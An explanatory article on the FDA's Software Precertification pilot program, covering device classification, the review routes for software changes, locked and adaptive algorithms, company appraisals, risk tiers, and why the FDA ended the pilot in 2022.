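# The FDA's software precertification pilot and the oversight of frequently updated AI

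## How the FDA reviews medical software, and why updates are a problem

The Software Precertification Pilot Program (Pre-Cert) was an experiment by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. From 2017 to 2022, the FDA explored whether it could appraise the companies that make medical software and then review their individual products less, or not at all. It ended the pilot without adopting the approach, but the problem that prompted it remains. Congress wrote the core of American device law in 1976, when medical technology was largely analog, according to three FDA officials (Kadakia, Patel and Shah, 2020, *Advancing digital health*). Software makers revise their products much more often than makers of analog equipment did, and developers of general-purpose AI models now revise theirs every few weeks or months.

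### When software counts as a device

Whether a program is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do, not on how it works. Sarata (2023), in *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, a background report for Congress, gives the statutory definition, under which a device is an instrument, machine or similar article meant for diagnosing a disease or another condition, or for preventing, treating, easing or curing disease. A phone app that diagnoses irregular heart rhythms is a device, but, as Kadakia and colleagues explain, a video-calling platform is not, even when a doctor uses it to see patients.

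In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), the working plan for the pilot, lists them: programs for running a health care facility, programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle, certain electronic patient records, programs that merely store or display data, and some limited tools that support clinicians' decisions.

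Much of the remaining software is built into a machine, like the code that controls an infusion pump. The rest is software as a medical device (SaMD), which has a medical purpose but is not part of a hardware device. One example is a program that runs on an ordinary hospital computer and checks scans for tumors.

### Three classes, three routes to market

Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 after years of hearings and public concern over injuries from the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive. Writing as head of the FDA's device center, Tarver (2026) describes Congress's goal in *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments* as "a reasonable assurance of the safety and effectiveness of medical devices", a phrase that is still the legal standard. To reach that goal, Congress created three classes of devices based on how much regulation they need.

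Class I is for low-risk products such as elastic bandages. They need only general controls, which apply to nearly all devices: the maker registers with the FDA, lists the product, labels it properly and reports problems. Class II is for moderate-risk products (Sarata's example is a stethoscope) and adds special controls. These are requirements, such as a performance standard or a patient registry, that apply to every device of a given type, whoever makes it. Class III is for high-risk products such as silicone breast implants, which normally need the FDA's direct approval. The FDA has sorted devices into more than 1,700 generic types, and a product's class depends on its type, not on its maker's record.

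Most Class I products can be sold without premarket review, the FDA's examination of a device before it goes on sale. There are three main review routes for other products.

The most used route is the 510(k), named after a section of the statute. At least 90 days before selling a device, the maker notifies the FDA and shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Sarata reports that the FDA cleared 3,173 devices through this route in 2017, 82 percent of all the devices it cleared or approved that year. In 2018, the FDA used this route to clear a phone app that helps people with opioid use disorder stay in their recovery programs.

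New types of device have no predicate, so the law automatically puts them in Class III "regardless of the risk they pose", as the FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification* states. Products of low or moderate risk can leave Class III through De Novo classification. The maker proposes a class and, for Class II, the special controls it thinks would suffice. The statute gives the FDA 120 days to decide. If the agency agrees, it creates a new device type, and later products can use the device as their predicate. A video game that treats attention problems in children with ADHD reached the market through De Novo in 2020.

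Premarket approval, the route for Class III devices, is the most demanding. The maker must submit scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, often from clinical trials, and the FDA also checks whether the manufacturing meets its quality rules. The review nominally takes 180 days but can run longer. In 1998 the FDA used this route to approve the ImageChecker, a system that scanned mammograms and marked suspicious spots for the radiologist. In 2020 the agency moved several kinds of image-reading software, including programs that look for lung nodules on X-rays, from Class III to Class II, so new programs of these kinds can now use a 510(k).

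"Reasonable assurance" therefore covers different amounts of evidence. In a premarket approval the FDA judges the device directly, while in a 510(k) it judges how the device compares with a predicate, so the assurance is only as good as what is known about the predicate. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, concluded in 2011 that the FDA was not thoroughly evaluating the safety and effectiveness of devices on the 510(k) route. The FDA has since tightened the process, but it is still based on the comparison. This matters for Pre-Cert because the FDA promised that software from precertified companies would meet the same statutory standard as other devices, and for most software that standard meant equivalence to a product already on sale.

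### The quality rules

The FDA also regulates how device makers run their operations. The Quality System regulation (21 CFR Part 820) has long required them to review and approve every design change, check that the changed product meets its specification, and keep records that an FDA investigator can demand to see. A revised version, based on the international standard ISO 13485, took effect in February 2026.

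These duties apply whether or not a change goes to the FDA for review. The agency's guidance to manufacturers, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), counts bug fixes, patches and even "tweaks" as design changes under the regulation. It says that for many of them, complying with the quality rules is enough to assure safety and effectiveness without a new submission. So the FDA already relies on a company's internal processes instead of product review for changes that don't need a new submission, and Pre-Cert would have relied on them for much more.

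### Where the line falls

21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) requires the maker of a device on the 510(k) route to file a new submission before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change in its intended use. The same rule covers most devices that entered the market through the De Novo route. Changes to devices with premarket approval go through a separate system of supplements, where a significant software change generally means another 180-day review and a minor one gets a quicker review.

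The word "could" makes the rule stricter than it may appear. The FDA counts good effects as well as bad ones, so a change meant to improve patients' results significantly will probably need a submission. If the risk assessment finds that a change could have a significant effect, the maker must file even when all of its own tests go as expected. Software also fails systematically, so ordinary statistics often cannot give the probability of a failure. When the maker cannot estimate the probability of harm, the FDA advises going by the severity of the harm alone.

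The maker makes the decision. The FDA's guidance leads it through a series of questions:

- Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity?
- Does it only bring the software back to the specification that the FDA cleared?
- Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, or call for a new or different safeguard against such harm?
- Could it significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job?

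If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, the maker usually writes up its reasoning and keeps it on file. A yes to either of the last two usually means the maker needs a new 510(k) and may not sell the changed version until the FDA clears it. The FDA concedes in the same document that it and manufacturers have sometimes disagreed about what "major" and "significant" mean.

Consider an invented program that reads chest X-rays and marks possible lung nodules, which the FDA has cleared for use in adults.

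Suppose first that the program sometimes fails to call up a patient's earlier X-rays for comparison, although its specification requires it to. The maker corrects the code so that the program does what the FDA cleared it to do, then documents the fix and releases it. The FDA reaches the same result in its own example of an image archive that failed to fetch earlier studies. The outcome can also depend on the cause of the bug, as in the FDA's example of a laboratory analyzer that wrongly merged new records with old ones. If the cause is a coding error and the requirements don't change, the maker only has to document the fix. If the cause is a badly worded requirement and the repair changes the specification, the maker must go on to the questions about risk and performance, even though a user might see no difference between the two faults.

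Next the maker retrains the program on X-rays from twenty more hospitals, and it now finds more nodules. It takes the same kind of image and serves the same purpose, but its clinical performance has changed. The closest case in the FDA's guidance is an improved algorithm for detecting dangerous heart rhythms in intensive care, which needs a new 510(k). In an April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the FDA said it expected many changes to machine learning products to involve retraining on new data or altering the algorithm's architecture. Under the 2017 guidance, these changes would be subject to premarket review.

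Finally, the maker wants to offer the program for children, which might mean changing only the label and none of the code. The FDA still treats extending use from adults to children as a change related to intended use. For a new indication, the current regulation in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules, requires the maker to supply data on how the new use might affect safety and effectiveness. Substantial equivalence also requires the same intended use as the predicate, so if the FDA decides that reading children's X-rays is a different use, and no device on the market has it, the maker can't use the 510(k) route and has to try De Novo.

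### The pace of software

In January 2019 the FDA wrote that makers of hardware devices modify their products "every few months to years", while software developers do so "every few weeks to months". It concluded that its traditional approach did not suit the faster cycle and could delay patients' access to improved products.

Suppose a company releases a new version of its software every four weeks. If each version needed a 510(k) and each review took 90 days, the company would have three more versions ready before it could sell the one under review. Companies modifying their own devices can submit a shorter form, the Special 510(k), which the FDA typically handles within 30 days. They can use it only if well-established methods exist for evaluating the change and a summary of the data is enough for the reviewer.

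The maker has to compare each new version with the one the FDA last cleared, not with the previous release. Several minor changes can therefore require a new review together, even if none of them would alone.

FDA review delays only the updates that could significantly affect the clinical result. A company can patch security holes, fix bugs and change its logo every week without asking the FDA, provided that it checks the changes and keeps records. Changes that could significantly affect the clinical result may be a small part of the work on conventional software, but they are the normal reason for updating a product based on machine learning, since developers train it on more data to get different and better answers.

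### Locked and adaptive algorithms

When the maker retrains an algorithm, the result is a distinct new version that someone can test and submit, but some algorithms can change without that step. The FDA's 2019 paper defined a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. A fixed decision tree is locked, and so is a complex classifier once its training is over. The maker can still update a locked algorithm, and the new version is then locked too. An adaptive algorithm changes its own behavior through a defined learning process as new data come in. The FDA divided this process into learning, which determines how the algorithm should change, and updating, which puts the new version into use. The same X-ray might get one answer before the update and another after it.

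An adaptive version of the X-ray program could, for example, tune itself to the patients of each hospital that uses it. The process might be fully automatic, with no one at the company checking whether a particular change needs a new FDA review. Each hospital might soon have its own version, slightly different from the one the FDA cleared. The agency wrote in 2019 that the AI-based software it had authorized so far was typically locked, and that it had not designed its traditional review system for adaptive algorithms. It proposed approving a plan for future changes along with the original device.

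A frontier model, a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, is usually closer to a locked algorithm, because its developer keeps its weights (the numbers set in training that determine how it responds) fixed between releases. It doesn't fit the definition perfectly, because such models generally choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently. After release, the developer can issue new weights or rewrite the system instructions, the standing text that the model receives with each user's request. It can also connect the model to new tools, such as web search or code execution, and add or adjust safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Any of these changes can alter what the model does for users, though only new weights change the model itself.

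## What precertification would have done

The FDA launched the pilot on July 27, 2017. In the notice announcing it, *Fostering Medical Innovation* (2017), the agency expressed particular concern about review delays for low-risk software. If a company reliably made good software, the FDA could shorten or skip the review of its products. That would save the company time and money and let the agency spend more effort on riskier products.

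The FDA had reasons to evaluate the company as well as the product. In Working Model 1.0, the January 2019 version of its plan, the FDA argued that evaluating a program's code may not show how safe or effective the program is, partly because software often affects patients indirectly. A maker can also fix software quickly after release, so patients' safety depends partly on how well the maker notices and responds to faults.

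More than 100 companies expressed interest. In September 2017 the FDA announced the nine it had chosen:

- Apple and Samsung
- Fitbit, which made activity trackers
- Verily, the life sciences company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet
- Johnson & Johnson and Roche, two large health care companies
- Pear Therapeutics, which developed apps for doctors to prescribe
- Phosphorus, a genetic testing company
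- Tidepool, a nonprofit that makes software for people with diabetes

To be eligible, a company needed a track record in software and had to measure its own quality with key performance indicators (KPIs), such as the rate of failed software releases. It also had to share those measurements, describe its quality system, collect data on how its products performed in use, and let FDA staff visit. The agency wanted small and large firms, makers of low-risk and high-risk products, and some companies from outside the device industry. But all nine companies had volunteered, and the FDA had picked them partly for their record of quality, so they were not typical software makers.

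### A proposal that the FDA never put into effect

The FDA invited public comment on each draft of its plan and called the public the pilot's "tenth participant". After an early concept paper, *Software Precertification Program Model*, it published the first full draft, *Developing a Software Precertification Program*, in April 2018, a revision that June, and Working Model 1.0 in January 2019.

Precertification was voluntary under version 1.0. The FDA would appraise a company, decide how much review each of its products needed, conduct a shorter review where needed, and monitor the products after release. The plan covered software as a medical device, including products based on machine learning. The agency acknowledged that it might need new powers from Congress to carry out the plan fully.

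The FDA never precertified a company. The concept paper had included a step for determining each participant's status, but the agency had dropped it by 2019. Participants went through mock appraisals instead. The FDA's list of frequently asked questions, *Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, ruled out giving any of them "a stamp of precertification". Products that needed clearance or approval still went through the ordinary routes. According to the same list, the pilot was still in its "modeling" phase in 2020, with two more phases required before a permanent program could open. The FDA closed the pilot in September 2022 with a final report. *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* concluded that the approach was not practical under existing law.

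### Appraising the company

Culture and procedures can vary a lot between the divisions of a large firm, so in April 2018 the FDA expected to precertify business units or "centers of excellence", not whole corporations. Under version 1.0, a company would define the boundaries of the unit before it applied, and the FDA would later collect KPIs only from within those boundaries.

A large manufacturer could therefore have put forward its best-run team and left out the rest. That would have done little harm if the team worked independently and only its own products benefited. But a team may rely on other parts of the company, such as security or customer support, and in 2018 the FDA was still asking the public how to account for corporate processes.

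The FDA would then conduct an Excellence Appraisal, its assessment of the unit's processes, culture and performance measures. It would judge the unit on five principles:

- **Product quality:** the unit develops, tests and maintains its software to a high standard.
- **Patient safety:** it treats safety as critical in every decision.
- **Clinical responsibility:** it evaluates its products' clinical effects responsibly and deals properly with labeling and ease of use.
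- **Cybersecurity responsibility:** it protects its products and works with others to address security problems.
- **Proactive culture:** it looks for problems, finds out what users need and keeps learning.

Principles this broad are hard to check, so the FDA divided them into nearly fifty elements in twelve domains, which it took from an international guide to quality management for medical software.

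| Domain | Example of what a company would show |
|---|---|
| Leadership and organizational support | Staff have the power to act on issues affecting patient safety |
| Transparency | Staff at all levels can see how the organization is performing |
| People | The company has access to skilled employees with clinical knowledge |
| Infrastructure and work environment | The company learns quickly from failures and near misses |
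| Risk management | It handles reports of security flaws from outsiders |
| Configuration management and change control | It can restore an earlier version in an emergency |
| Measurement, analysis and improvement | Lessons from real-world data reach the developers |
| Outsourced work and products | The company avoids outside components with known security flaws |
| Requirements management | It understands how the software's output relates to the patient's condition |
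| Design and development | Its products fail safely and visibly |
| Verification and validation | It releases software in stages and tests it with users |
| Deployment and maintenance | It can push safety and security updates to users |

The company would choose its own evidence for each element. It would describe what it did, explain how it measured the results, and provide its key performance indicators with their targets and trends. Certificates under standards such as ISO 13485 could count as evidence, but the FDA did not plan to require any particular certificate.

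The appraisal would take two to five days, depending on the company's size, the complexity of its processes and the number of products the appraisers sampled. They would identify the most important processes, look at products the company had made with them, and talk to the technical and clinical staff who did the work.

The appraisers would look at whether a company's way of working produced good results, rather than checking its compliance with a set of rules as an auditor does. The FDA said the appraisal was "not intended to serve as an audit". It wanted a startup and a multinational to be able to qualify with quite different procedures.

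This flexibility made the choice of KPIs important, as two of the FDA's examples show. In one, a company counts the bugs that return because of poor control over software versions, a number that should fall if it manages updates well. In the other, a company tracks how fast it brings changes to market and whether users' comments become more positive after it adds a feature, to show that it learns from real-world data. The FDA noted that the second company's two KPIs served a business goal, getting more people to use the software. Both could improve while the product became less accurate. The FDA planned to build a library of KPIs that high-performing companies used, and hoped to learn which measures indicated a better organization.

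In April 2018 the FDA asked whether a company that had earned precertification with one development method should keep it when using another. Nine months later, the agency was still considering how to assess companies that used machine learning.

The FDA wanted to eventually accredit outside organizations to conduct the appraisals as rigorously as its own staff would. It would monitor the quality of their work and use their findings to inform its own regulatory decisions. During the 2019 tests, the FDA kept the main responsibility for the appraisals.

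### Two levels of precertification

A company that demonstrated excellence in all five principles would receive one of two levels of precertification. Level 1 would let companies with a limited record of developing, delivering and maintaining products release certain lower-risk software without review. Companies with a proven record would receive Level 2, which extended the exemption to certain moderate-risk software.

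A firm with no medical product on the market could have qualified. The FDA wanted to give newcomers of any size the opportunity, reasoning that they might already have the culture, processes and systems to make good medical software, and the capacity to find and fill their own gaps. But appraisers would have had few or no past results to check a newcomer's account of its processes against.

The experience required for Level 2 changed between drafts. The concept paper required experience in health care, and the April 2018 draft narrowed this to a record with medical devices. In June 2018 the FDA broadened the requirement to a record with products in general and asked the public whether the change made sense. Version 1.0 kept the broader wording, so a company with long experience in consumer software and none in medicine might have reached Level 2. However, Alon, Stern and Torous (2020), in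 *Assessing the Food and Drug Administration's Risk-Based Framework for Software Precertification*, took that level to require a history of safe and effective health care products.

### How much review each product would need

A maker would first determine its product's risk type to find out whether the product needed review. The FDA took the types, numbered I to IV, from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of regulators from several countries. The types are separate from the three legal classes of device, so a Type I product is not necessarily a Class I device.

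The type depends partly on the patient's condition. A critical condition is life-threatening or requires major treatment, sometimes urgently. A serious condition progresses at a moderate pace, is often curable, and does not normally need urgent treatment. A non-serious condition develops slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

The software's risk category also depends on what it contributes to the medical decision. Software that provides therapy or detects a disease falls under "treat or diagnose". Software that helps with treatment or diagnosis, or identifies early signs of disease, "drives" clinical management. Software that only lists options or brings relevant information together "informs" clinical management.

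The table below shows how the FDA combined the risk type with the company's level and the kind of change. The entries follow the April 2018 draft, which gives each one separately, and version 1.0 kept the same scheme. "Both levels" means that every precertified company would need a streamlined review, a shortened form that relies on the appraisal. "Level 1 only" means that Level 2 companies would need no review.

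| Risk type | Condition and role of the software | First release | Major change | Minor change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Critical, treats or diagnoses | Both levels | Both levels | No review |
| III | Critical, drives care | Both levels | Level 1 only | No review |
| III | Serious, treats or diagnoses | Both levels | Level 1 only | No review |
| II | Serious, drives care | Level 1 only | Level 1 only | No review |
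| II | Non-serious, treats or diagnoses | Level 1 only | No review | No review |
| II | Critical, informs care | Level 1 only | No review | No review |
| I | Non-serious, drives care | No review | No review | No review |
| I | Serious, informs care | No review | No review | No review |
| I | Non-serious, informs care | No review | No review | No review |

The FDA had not yet worked out which changes would count as major. It planned to start from its 2017 guidance on software changes, so retraining that altered an algorithm's performance would presumably have counted as major.

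A hypothetical phone app that examines photos of toenails for early signs of fungal infection would be Type I, because the condition develops slowly and needs only minor treatment, and identifying early signs counts as driving care. A company precertified at either level could release the app without FDA review, and could later retrain it to recognize more infections or fix a display bug, also without review. The company would still have to register and list the app, supply a description for the FDA to publish on its website, and monitor how the app performed. If the company began to claim that the app could find skin cancer under the nail, the app would move up to Type III or IV, because that condition is critical.

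A hypothetical program that diagnoses strokes from brain scans would be Type IV, because a stroke is life-threatening and needs urgent treatment. The FDA would review the first release whatever the company's level, and would review the program again after retraining that changed its performance. A small bug fix would need no review, but the ordinary rules usually don't require one either if the fix only restores the program to its cleared specification. Precertification would have made reviews of this program shorter but hardly less frequent.

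The company's level would have mattered only for Type II and III products. A Level 2 company could have retrained a Type III product and released the new version without FDA review, even if the software helped doctors manage a life-threatening disease.

Types III and IV would sometimes have been hard to tell apart. The chest X-ray program described earlier marks possible lung nodules, which can be cancer, a critical condition. If marking nodules counts as detecting disease, the program is Type IV, and if it counts as identifying early signs, the program is Type III. A Level 2 company would need a review after retraining a Type IV program but not a Type III one. The maker would write the statement that determined the type, and FDA staff would check it. Some commenters found the international framework too complex, and the FDA promised to clarify its terms in a separate document.

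Alon and colleagues applied the risk types to real apps. In June 2019 they took the top ten apps for each of six conditions, including depression and diabetes, from each of Apple's and Google's app stores, 120 in all. Two people independently tried and classified each app, then resolved disagreements by discussion. They judged that 95 of the apps addressed non-serious conditions, so the risk type depended mostly on what an app did. A meditation app that claimed to relieve anxiety was Type II because it offered treatment, so a Level 1 company would need a review before releasing it.

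Of the 120 apps, 58 would have escaped review whichever level their makers held. These apps were more likely to collect health information such as step counts (41 percent versus 15 percent) and to take data from outside devices such as smartwatches (26 percent versus 8 percent). The researchers found no standard measure that separated exempt apps from the rest, and they raised concerns about the exempt apps' privacy and data security. However, the risk types were never meant to measure privacy, and some of the apps may not have been medical devices at all. The study therefore gives little evidence about whether the exempt apps were medically unsafe.

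### The shorter review

An ordinary submission for medical software includes many documents whose main use is to show that the maker has a sound development process. The appraisal would already have covered that process, so the streamlined review would leave these documents out and concentrate on the product. For the stroke program, the company would still provide:

- an explanation of how the clinical algorithm works
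- the clinical data and their analysis
- test protocols and results that demonstrate the program's performance
- an analysis of hazards and of the measures that control them
- a cybersecurity file, including a model of likely threats
- the program's requirements, architecture and revision history
- the labeling and instructions for use
- a demonstration of the program

The company would also provide whatever the legal route required, such as a comparison with a predicate device for a 510(k). For lower-risk products, it could leave out the revision history and submit only a summary of the validation tests.

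In June 2018 the FDA listed the software documents it typically received in a 510(k). The list included configuration management, the development environment, developers' own tests and known bugs, but none of these has its own entry among the streamlined elements in version 1.0. An appraisal could cover how a company manages versions or tests code, but it could not reveal the known bugs in a particular product if it took place before the company finished that product. The FDA would have learned of those bugs only if they came up elsewhere in the submission, for example in the validation results.

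The agency wanted the review to be more interactive, and considered having reviewers share screens with the company, consult its test logs or look into its development environment. It aimed to decide faster than in an ordinary review but set no deadline, and it expected review time to depend on the amount and complexity of the clinical data. Streamlining would therefore probably have saved the smallest share of review time on products that need extensive clinical evidence, such as the stroke program.

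If the FDA turned a product down, it would go over the gaps in the evidence with the company and plan a new submission. After repeated failures, the agency would reassess the company's precertification.

### Monitoring products in use

A precertified company would have to monitor the real-world performance of each product it brought to market through the program. The monitoring would cover patients' health and safety, users' experience, and the product's accuracy, reliability and security. Products that the FDA had cleared before the company was precertified would be exempt.

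The company would propose which data to collect, how often and in what form, and set goals for each measure. The FDA would review this plan and agree on it with the company. The agency would then receive trends and summaries but not the raw data. The company would also send periodic reports on its key performance indicators (KPIs), perhaps every quarter, explaining any unusual results and what it had done about them. The FDA did not intend to publish these reports.

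In one of the FDA's examples, a company sells software that helps radiologists find disease in images. The company records each case in which the software reports disease and the radiologist disagrees, and counts it as a false positive. When the trend worsens, the company traces the problem to a defect and issues an update, after FDA authorization if the change requires it. The FDA sees in the next report that the trend has reversed, which counts in favor of keeping the company's precertification. This measure would catch software that raised too many false alarms, but not a tumor that both the software and the radiologist missed. To find missed tumors, the company would need another source, such as patients' later diagnoses.

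Monitoring could also help other manufacturers. In another of the FDA's examples, users complain about a product that analyzes signals from another company's wearable sensor. The product's maker finds that the sensor now takes readings at a different rate and adjusts its algorithm. The FDA can then warn other companies whose software relies on the same sensor.

The FDA was willing to accept less certainty before release in exchange for this information. For example, it might accept a clinical study with a lower level of statistical confidence for a moderate-risk product meant for a small group of patients, if the company collected further data for two years after release. A company that kept dealing with problems promptly might be able to report and be appraised less often.

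### Keeping precertification

Precertification would not last indefinitely. The FDA listed several events that might lead it to appraise a company again:

- significant problems with patients or products that keep recurring
- a safety signal that keeps returning in the monitoring data
- a major restructuring that affects the unit's leadership, team and activities
- a merger or acquisition that affects the quality system the FDA appraised
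- efforts at improvement that may change how well the company performs
- a move into new activities or a new clinical field

For the last two, the FDA might have conducted a shorter appraisal or only reviewed documents about the change. A company that had earned precertification with apps for skin conditions might therefore have moved into stroke diagnosis without a full new appraisal, even though its staff's clinical knowledge was part of what the FDA had assessed. The stroke program itself would still have needed a streamlined review.

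The FDA set no fixed term for precertification in version 1.0. It also did not explain what would happen to products that had gone on sale without review if their maker lost its precertification.

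## What the FDA's tests of the approach found

The FDA wanted to compare precertification with ordinary review before relying on it. In its 2019 Test Plan, published alongside version 1.0, it planned to test whether an appraisal and a streamlined review together gave as good a basis for judging a product's safety and effectiveness as a full submission. It would test this first on submissions it had already decided, then on new ones.

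### How the tests worked

For the retrospective test, FDA staff would take a complete past submission and review only the parts that a precertified company would still have to send. They would list what else they needed to reach a decision, then check whether an appraisal of the company would have supplied it.

In the prospective test, the FDA would appraise a company that was about to submit a product, and the company would then file a De Novo request or 510(k) with everything the law required. FDA staff would assemble a mock streamlined package from the appraisal and the submission, and mask the rest. A separate team would try to reach a decision from the package, and could ask to see particular masked documents if it found gaps. The official decision would rest on the full submission, so a failure of the new method could not put a poorly reviewed product on sale.

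Both tests measured the approach against the FDA's ordinary review. Agreement between the two would show that reviewers could reach the same conclusions with fewer documents, but not that the products were safe, because both reviews could miss the same fault.

The standard for success was loose. The FDA would consider the model confirmed when its framework "remains static over multiple premarket submissions", meaning that staff no longer needed to change it. The agency did not specify how many submissions this required or what rate of disagreement was acceptable. It also wrote that by the end it "will have demonstrated" that the evidence met the legal requirements, which assumed that the model's development would succeed.

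### Reviewing old submissions again

The FDA finished the retrospective test in the first half of 2019. In a mid-year update that July, it wrote that reviewers with software experience generally said they could reach a decision from a mock appraisal summary and the streamlined package. *FDA Validates Streamlined Review of SaMD Under PreCert Pilot* (Mulero, 2019) reports that the staff had picked the submissions at random from different product areas. The FDA did not state how many submissions or reviewers it used, how often a reviewer could not decide, or whether the new decisions matched the original ones.

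The FDA's team wrote the mock summary from public comments and what they had seen on visits to the pilot participants. It did not describe the companies that had made the products. The test could therefore show whether a favorable summary would be enough for a reviewer, but not whether appraisers could produce an accurate one for a real company.

In its final report of September 2022, the FDA gave a less favorable account of the retrospective test. It had found two workable ways to tell a reviewer about an appraisal. The reviewer could be given a bare statement that the company was precertified and accept it without looking further, or be given a detailed report and study it in depth for the product under review. High-level summaries raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had never seen an appraisal. The FDA had not mentioned this problem in 2019.

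The two accounts are compatible, since a reviewer can reach a decision and still have many questions. But the later finding is a problem for the whole approach. Reviewers who get only a statement must take the company's processes on trust, while giving them the full report means they have to examine those processes again for every product, which uses up much of the time precertification was supposed to save. A short summary was the obvious compromise, but it worked worst of the three.

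### Appraising real companies

By July 2019 the FDA had conducted "several" appraisals of pilot participants, each lasting three or four days. Each appraisal team included at least a software expert, a clinical expert, and specialists in premarket review, compliance and business operations. The FDA never published a total, and in 2022 it again mentioned only "several in-person pilot appraisals". Other companies had also volunteered for the tests, but Lenz (2020) noted in *FDA Pre-Cert Program Update* that it was unclear how many had taken part or what kind of companies they were.

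Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA tried appraisals in which companies sent evidence in advance and met staff remotely. The agency's 2020 progress report, *Developing the Software Precertification Program*, described this as an apparently viable alternative to a visit lasting several days. Two years later, the FDA still found remote appraisals valuable but said the in-person ones had gone into considerably more depth.

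The 2020 progress report also gave the first results from comparing mock packages with full submissions. Reviewers needed the documents that linked a product's clinical evaluation to its intended use and performance. The appraisals gave them useful context about how the company developed and tested software. However, the FDA found "variability" in which masked documents reviewers needed to reach an outcome comparable to an ordinary review's.

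This was a serious problem for a program meant to shorten submissions. To tell companies which documents to leave out, the FDA had to know which ones an appraisal made unnecessary, and that kept changing. The agency did not report whether the variation came from the product, the company or the reviewer, and said it was still looking for the sources. Clearer instructions might have helped if reviewers were the cause, but no single list of exemptions would have worked if products were.

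The FDA did not report how many products it had compared in this way. It planned to get more test cases from submissions it had already authorized. In 2022 it concluded that new De Novo submissions had not been the best way to test the model, partly because legal constraints had left it with few devices.

The FDA's tests of monitoring software after release had mixed results. Companies already tracked many measures of user experience and software performance, and many also tracked how quickly they dealt with safety risks. The FDA had more trouble finding measures of health benefit. For example, it could have learned more easily whether a depression app was crashing less often than whether its users were less depressed.

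### More than 250 ways to measure a company

The FDA had hoped to use key performance indicators to compare companies that worked in different ways. It collected more than 250 indicators from site visits, appraisals, a public workshop, written comments and published literature. Many overlapped because companies used different words and calculations for much the same thing. The FDA sorted the indicators into nine categories.

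| Category | One measure the FDA observed |
|---|---|
| Complaints | Complaints in a period, divided by units sold |
| Data quality | Data errors, divided by the number of items in the data set |
| Defects | Confirmed defects per thousand lines of code |
| Device activations and user adherence | Products that users activate, divided by products sold |
| Regression testing | Share of repeated tests that fail after a change |
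| Releases | Failed deployments in a rolling 30-day period |
| Rollbacks | Time a product is unavailable while the company restores an earlier version |
| Services | Share of the time that the product is able to work |
| Security | Average length of a security incident |

Even a simple measure like defect density, the number of confirmed defects per thousand lines of code, can mislead. Suppose one company confirms 30 defects in a program of 60,000 lines, for a density of 0.5. Another company needs 120,000 lines to do the same job and also confirms 30 defects, so its density is 0.25. The second company looks twice as good, although its users face just as many defects. If the first company then tests more thoroughly and confirms 45 defects, its density rises to 0.75, even though its software has not become worse.

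Regression tests check whether a change has broken something that used to work. The failure rate covers only the parts of the program that the change was not supposed to affect. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a company repeats 2,000 such tests after an update and 10 fail, a rate of 0.5 percent. Adding 2,000 easy tests that all pass would lower the rate to 0.25 percent, even though the same 10 tests still fail. The measure also fits ordinary code better than machine learning. Retraining can change a model's answer to any input, so it may be hard to identify a part of the model that the change should not have affected.

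Some measures have names that don't match their formulas. The "deployment failure rate" is a count that isn't divided by the number of releases, so a company with two failures in sixty releases would score worse than one whose only release failed. The "user training completeness rate" is the share of help-desk calls that result from inadequate training, so it goes up when training gets worse.

A company can still learn a lot from the trend in a KPI such as defect density if it calculates the figure the same way every month, and the FDA found that it learned more from such figures than from written procedures alone. Comparing companies is harder, because the FDA would have needed common definitions and some idea of what counted as a good score. It published formulas in 2022 but no thresholds.

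### Appraisals without fixed criteria

The FDA did not want to constrain the appraisals too early, so it held the initial ones without first choosing criteria or KPIs. It expected the visits to help it choose them later. This was a sensible way to learn how software companies work, but the FDA concluded that the results were not specific enough for regulatory decisions.

If one company shows appraisers its defect density and another shows how quickly it answers complaints, the appraisers can't rank them, though both may be well run. A reviewer who later receives a product from the second company can't tell from a finding of a good culture of quality whether the appraisers looked at how the company finds defects, and so can't tell whether it is safe to skip the testing records.

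The FDA did learn to distinguish degrees of maturity among companies. Some could show that they followed their documented processes. Others could also show which KPIs they used to support the safety and effectiveness of their devices. The most mature could point to specific times when a KPI had led them to improve a process or product. These levels describe how a company uses its measurements, but they don't establish how accurate its products are.

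The FDA said that for any future program it would have to define in advance what appraisers would evaluate and set up specially trained teams that produce standardized results. It also said that appraisals had to accommodate different ways of developing software. These aims partly conflict, because each measure the FDA makes compulsory leaves a company less room to choose evidence that suits its methods.

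### What an appraisal could not replace

The FDA's most important conclusion was that appraisals would not be enough to replace device-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity "for all moderate-risk devices". This wording leaves open that an appraisal might be enough for some of them. But the FDA said it needed further work before it could identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. It considered individual reviews particularly valuable for higher-risk and novel devices.

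This undercut the main benefit of version 1.0, which was that companies could release some products without review. After five years, the FDA could not say which products should qualify.

Clinical performance is hard to judge by appraising the company. For the stroke program described earlier, an appraisal can establish that the developers test every version on scans from several hospitals and investigate each error, but not how many strokes the current version misses. Two programs from the same excellent team can differ greatly in accuracy because one task is harder or one set of training scans is worse. Security also varies between products, since attackers can exploit different weaknesses in a program that connects to hospital records than in one that runs only on a patient's phone.

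The FDA still thought that appraisals could spare companies from documenting the same development process for every product. It suggested that a future system could appraise makers of devices at every level of risk, then focus the remaining product reviews on clinical data, cybersecurity and anything else an appraisal could not reveal. This would shorten reviews and might reduce their number, but it is more modest than the FDA's original idea.

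The study of 120 health apps by Alon and colleagues illustrates how hard it is to identify low-risk products. The researchers rated all 20 diabetes apps as exempt from review, but only 3 of the 20 anxiety apps and 4 of the 20 schizophrenia apps. They counted schizophrenia as critical but rated no diabetes app as serious or critical. Someone who considered diabetes a serious condition would have sent some of the diabetes apps to review.

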